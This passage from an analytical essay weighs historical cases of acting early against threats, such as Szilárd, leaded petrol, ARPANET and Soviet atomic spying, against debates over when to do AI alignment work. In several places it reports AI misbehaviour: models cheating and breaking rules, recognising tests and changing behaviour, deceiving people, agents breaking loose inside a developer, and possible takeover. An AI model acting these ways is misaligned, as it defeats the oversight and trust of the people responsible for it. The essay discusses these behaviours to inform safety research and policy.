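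| Criterion | A case scores high if | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Years in advance | People acted long before the threat | 20 |
| Feedback | They could not tell whether their work was succeeding | 10 |
| Complexity | The solution needed a complicated prediction | 5 |
| Novelty | Nobody had solved a similar problem | 3 |
| Severity | The threat was of global importance | 2 |
| Scientific concern | Most scientists were not worried | 2 |
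| Specificity | The solution had no other use | 2 |

The first two criteria carry 30 of the 44 weighting points. Szilárd's actions, which AI Impacts included for comparison, scored highest at 7.24. Efforts against antibiotic resistance scored 7.11, and Open Quantum Safe, a project to develop quantum-resistant encryption, scored 6.80. The Asilomar conference, the other comparison case, scored 5.70. Clair Patterson's campaign against lead scored only 3.74 because he was fighting a harm that had already begun.

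AI Impacts found no clear example of people working decades ahead on a severe and complex problem without feedback, similar experience or wide scientific support. Its survey therefore can't show that such efforts fail.

The scores are very subjective. Korzekwa also gave each case a low and a high estimate, and the high ones were on average 80% above the low ones. More than half the cases had high estimates above Szilárd's best-guess score.

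The second-highest score also looks too generous. It rests on Alexander Fleming's 1945 Nobel lecture, in which he warned that people who took too little penicillin might make microbes resistant to it. AI Impacts puts the warning more than twenty years before the first documented resistant bacteria. That is roughly true of the bacterium that causes pneumonia, but doctors had reported resistant staphylococci in patients by 1942, three years before the lecture.

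The cases differed from AI safety work most on feedback. They averaged 3.8 on that criterion and none scored above 7, so people nearly always had some way to learn as they went. Before Katrina, planners in New Orleans could study earlier hurricanes. The Swiss, who built mountain fortifications against an invasion, could watch other countries' wars to see which weapons worked.

AI Impacts offers two readings of this. Feedback may be common even where people expect none, in which case AI researchers should get some too. Or AI may be a rare exception, because there may be no second chance after the first serious failure to control it. So far the first reading fits better, since researchers can already watch models cheat and break rules. But people had already experienced many hurricanes and wars, while no AI system has yet had the power to take over.

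### The case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson has argued for years that most of this work should wait. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he gave two general reasons. People will know more about AI later, and money saved now will pay for more research then. Anyone who wants to start early has to show that AI is an exception.

Hanson doubts the value of doing alignment work in advance. Engineers who design a nuclear power plant go through the plans and ask what would happen if a particular pipe burst, but they could not do this with only an abstract idea of a plant. He asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of preventing nuclear war. He also argues that most things go wrong on a small scale first. Each car crash kills only a few people, so engineers could wait for real crashes and learn from them.

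He still wanted some people to think about AI risk in general terms. He thought 100 would probably be enough, and perhaps even ten, and that part of their job would be to notice when the real work should start. He worried that a crowd of enthusiasts would exhaust the public's patience, as people who keep announcing the age of space colonisation have done.

Some of the older cases support him. Lana de Terzi was right that aircraft would attack cities, but nobody in 1670 could have designed an air defence. Szilárd thought of a chain reaction before fission was discovered, but this gave him hardly any lead. The Wrights succeeded with gliders they could test.

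Hanson's other claim, that problems will become apparent in time, fits the record less well. The password-guessing on ARPANET was a small, clear early sign, as Hanson would expect, but the network's designers did little about it before the Morris worm. Within weeks of the worm, the Pentagon's research agency set up a team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the defence against later attacks.

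Being able to see a problem also helps only if the people who see it tell others. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In an anniversary post of the same name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, but that the company began to admit it only at the end of July.

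In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and progress since then has been far faster than that estimate implied. But his argument for waiting never depended entirely on the date. He said people should work on concrete systems with concrete faults, and such systems now exist. By his test, it is time to work on cheating and break-ins. The remaining disagreement is about dangers that present systems are too weak to show.

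Hanson accepts that early work would make sense if one AI might suddenly leap far ahead of the rest. He thinks such a leap is unlikely, because most innovation comes in many small steps. In his essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he also argues that competing AIs would limit the harm any one of them could do, and that liability insurance could cover the damage from an AI that got out of control, as it does for cars. Insurance would not help after a disaster that also destroyed the insurers.

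Alignment research has one early success that resembles the gliders. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two short clips looked more like a backflip. Five years later, OpenAI used a version of this method to train ChatGPT. The researchers had started early, but they experimented on a working system. The method also made chatbots much easier to sell, which probably sped up the race to build stronger ones. Hatz describes a model of technology races in which safety work can increase the danger in this way, by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner.

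### Choosing a path early

In *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued that some of the most important choices come early, because today's research determines which kind of AI people will build, and some kinds will be harder to make safe. Researchers can abandon a dangerous approach fairly easily while it is decades from success, but once someone has published working code, it is too late to persuade the whole world not to run it.

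Byrnes also thinks people might see accidents and still not know how to prevent the next one. If human-level AI takes N years to build and the safety research takes N + 5, there will be five dangerous years. Starting the research only after the first accidents would make that period longer.

Leaded petrol is an example of an early choice that lasted. GM's researchers knew of an alternative before leaded petrol went on sale, but the industry kept using lead for decades.

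The internet's history only partly supports Byrnes, because engineers added some of its security late. Some early choices are also easy to reverse, such as the Wrights' decision to put the elevator in front.

Byrnes's advice is hard to follow because it is hard to know which path to avoid. Alice Hamilton could object to lead in 1925 because doctors already knew it was a poison. Twenty years ago, few people working on AI safety expected the leading systems to learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they could easily have chosen the wrong path to steer researchers away from.

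### What the atomic spies learned

Ord argues against the plan to make AI systems more powerful first and sort out safety just before they reach human level. He thinks leaks would leave no time for the safety work.

His evidence is Soviet spying on the atomic bomb. In July 1941 a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible, and by September John Cairncross, a minister's private secretary, had sent Moscow a summary. In 1944 the head of the Soviet project noted that his latest batch of stolen documents ran to about 3,000 pages. Even attempts at secrecy could reveal information. The first edition of the official American history of the bomb mentioned a problem that can stop a reactor, and the second edition left it out. Soviet readers compared the two line by line and realised that the missing sentence mattered.

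Ord estimates that even a developer with security as tight as Los Alamos had would lose its key ideas within two months to two years. Rivals would then be close behind, and the leader could not stop for safety work without risking its lead. He concludes that research on safety and control has to happen alongside the research that makes AI more powerful.

The history of the bomb does not quite support the last step of Ord's argument. The Soviets got many of the ideas quickly but tested their first bomb four years after the Americans, because they also had to find uranium and build reactors. Four years would be a long time for safety work. The argument may fit AI better, because someone who steals a finished model has the product itself, though they still need a lot of computer chips to run it. Ord admits that the Soviets were unusually successful spies, partly because many people abroad sympathised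 with communism. He suggests that a belief in open technology could have a similar effect today.

Biologists stopped for safety work in 1974. Ord thinks a leading AI developer could not do the same without falling behind, but the biologists all stopped together, so none of them lost ground to the others.

### Only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares give a different reason for not waiting. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quotes them as saying that developers must align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill them, and that the alignment must then carry over to conditions in which it could. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky compares this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground and send it new software in flight, but they can't reach it to make repairs.

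In *Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that accidents with weaker AI may not teach people enough. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant pipe. NASA later sent seven crews to land on the moon, and six succeeded. By contrast, when an AI misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without learning exactly what went wrong inside it.

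They also doubt that a disaster would prompt the right response. Covid-19 drew attention to laboratory safety, but they note that most research into making viruses more dangerous continued. They also cite the invasion of Iraq, which some American officials had wanted before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments respond to a shock with plans they already have, so people who want a halt to AI development should prepare a plan for it now.

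Others think smaller failures will teach developers a great deal. A commenter on *Irretrievability* quotes Christiano as writing that "we will be able to learn a lot about alignment from experiments". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that people might catch an AI trying to take over and learn from that. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied this, and that the question is whether people will learn enough. Several commenters concluded that the real disagreement is about how much of what works on a weak system will still work on a strong one.

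Most of what the Wrights learned on gliders carried over to the powered machine, since the controls they had developed also worked on it. But the powered machine tended to tip over in turns, which was new to them. They survived because they could crash and try again, and this one fault could have killed them if they had had only one try.

The weakened bacteria of the 1970s had a similar problem, since they proved hardier than people had believed. In both cases the advance work was good but contained a serious error that only testing revealed. That supports both Christiano's enthusiasm for experiments and Yudkowsky's fear of a final step that nobody can test.

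*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* makes the same point about an easier problem. Engineers could make many mistakes with steam engines because a mistake broke the machine or at worst killed the driver.

Even a correct prediction may not prevent an accident. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post says that at least two Soviet specialists had worked out that the type of reactor used at Chernobyl could explode. The technical fix seemed too expensive, so the manuals just included an instruction to avoid the dangerous conditions. But the control room did not display the figure operators needed to follow it.

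### How far should a warning change someone's mind?

These arguments matter only if the harm is likely enough to be worth preventing, and the record of old warnings can help estimate that likelihood. Suppose someone lists 1,000 harms that AI might do and expects 100 of them to happen. Practitioners of the five older technologies had warned of 12 of the 19 harms counted, or 63%. If AI practitioners do as well, they will warn of 63 of the 100 harms that happen. Suppose they also warn of 20% of the 900 that don't happen, which is 180. Then 63 of their 243 warnings will come true, so a harm they warn of has a 26% chance of happening, compared with 10% for the list as a whole.

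The general rule, named after the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, is

chance after a warning = (p × h) ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the chance before the warning, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless possibilities that people warn about.

The 20% is a guess, because nobody keeps a list of things that people didn't fear and that didn't happen. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature for supposed false alarms. Such a search can show how many alarms were false, but not how many harmless things people never suspected.

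The answer of 26% is far below the 80% rate at which scored warnings about the five technologies came true. Those warnings covered 19 harms that happened and only three that did not, so a harm picked from that list was likely to be real regardless of the warnings about it. A newly imagined harm from AI starts out less likely to be real.

The result also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that seems most like the new one. Each row below uses a different class. The last three columns show how a warning changes an initial probability estimate of 1%, 10% or 30%.

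| Reference class | Hit rate | False-alarm rate (assumed) | 1% becomes | 10% becomes | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of computer networks | 83% (5 of 6) | 10% | 8% | 48% | 78% |
| All harms from the five technologies | 63% (12 of 19) | 20% | 3% | 26% | 58% |
| The same, counting only fully correct warnings | 37% (7 of 19) | 20% | 2% | 17% | 44% |
| Runaway accidents | 63% (borrowed, since none happened) | 50% | 1% | 12% | 35% |

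An AI takeover shares features with both the first class and the last. A hostile AI would look for weaknesses, as hackers do, but a single mistake might also spread beyond anyone's control, as biologists feared in 1974. A starting estimate of 10% rises to either 48% or 12% depending on which class is used, and the record isn't enough to determine which class is right.

The starting estimate matters even more. Cotra (2026) argues in *Science and speculation* that scientists with different starting estimates agree only once the evidence is strong enough to overwhelm those differences, which can take a very long time. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the earth, and Cotra dates the scientific consensus to about eighty years later. If AI develops quickly, people may have to act while they still disagree.

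Further warnings add less evidence than they seem to. Ten researchers who have all read Bostrom's book do not provide ten independent pieces of evidence, so applying the formula ten times would overcount it. A low probability is also not necessarily a reason to do nothing, as Rabi pointed out to Fermi.

### How AI differs from the five technologies

Most of the differences between AI and the older technologies make the older cases less reassuring. An AI model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, which an aircraft wing cannot do. Engineers can trace a crash to a particular part, whereas developers understand only some of what an AI model has learned from its training data. Physicists in 1945 could calculate that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but nobody has an equally good theory of what a superintelligent AI would do.

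Hatz lists critics' objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons: AI has uses throughout the economy, private developers play a large part in building it, and software is much harder to detect than a uranium plant. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, because we learn something even from finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. For example, inspectors can't count copies of a program the way they count warheads.

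Unlike aeroplanes, AI can do some safety research itself, which could help. For example, it found weaknesses in encryption before criminals were known to have used them. This makes waiting more attractive, since better AI would be a better research assistant. But researchers would need to develop a way to check the AI's work before they depended on it.

Some researchers think AI differs much less from earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare it with electricity and the internet. They point out that people adopt new methods slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is a tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and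 gave doctors a flood of false alerts. Slow adoption gives people time to find such faults, but it doesn't protect against an AI that misbehaves inside the company developing it, before anyone has chosen to adopt it.

### Resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that alignment should be only one of many defences. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available, so they think making the leading companies' models safe will not be enough. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence and want it to become central.

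*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes how society can try to avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it, or repair the damage afterwards. A hospital worried about AI-assisted hackers could take old machines off the internet, fix software faults faster and keep copies of its records where an intruder can't reach them.

The strongest argument for resilience is that it does not require predicting the threat exactly. A hospital's spare records would be just as useful after a fire. But even broad preparations can miss a major problem, as when British officials overlooked homelessness before the Blitz.

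Governments may also find resilience easier to accept than controls on AI itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* sets out measures that would not restrict what companies can release, and discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in them. Ware said computer owners pay only for protection against visible dangers, which may partly explain governments' reluctance too.

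Resilience would do little against the disaster Yudkowsky and Soares fear, because nobody would be left to recover. Kapoor and colleagues think institutions and slow adoption will limit how fast AI changes society. They also report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, which they take as evidence that AI can't yet do open-ended research by itself. They plan to repeat the test with better models, and a different result would weaken their case.

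### What each position would pay for

| Position | Would pay for | The money is mostly wasted if |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Repairing faults in existing systems, up to about 100 people thinking about future ones, and a way to track progress | The first serious failure is too large to learn from |
| Byrnes | Research into which kinds of AI people can make safe | AI develops along a path nobody studied |
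| Ord | Safety research alongside all work on more powerful AI | The leading developer turns out to have years to spare |
| Christiano and Carlsmith | Experiments on current models, including attempts to catch them deceiving people | The lessons do not carry over to stronger systems |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Preparing governments to halt the development of superintelligence | Superintelligence would have been safe anyway |
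| Kapoor and colleagues | Stronger institutions, better defences and measurements of AI's real effects | AI improves faster than institutions can change |

Hanson, Ord and Christiano could all now support experiments on existing models, though for different reasons. Hanson wants concrete faults to study, Ord wants safety research to keep pace, and Christiano expects the lessons to apply to later models. The most similar older work is the glider flights and the mouse experiments, in which people who expected to go further first tested something too weak to do much harm.

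The record gives less support for spending heavily on a remedy for a machine that nobody can yet describe. It gives even less for assuming that people will act once a danger becomes obvious, since ARPANET's designers did not. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal is the hardest to judge from the record, because the closest precedent, the biologists' pause of 1974, was short and stopped only a few kinds of experiment.
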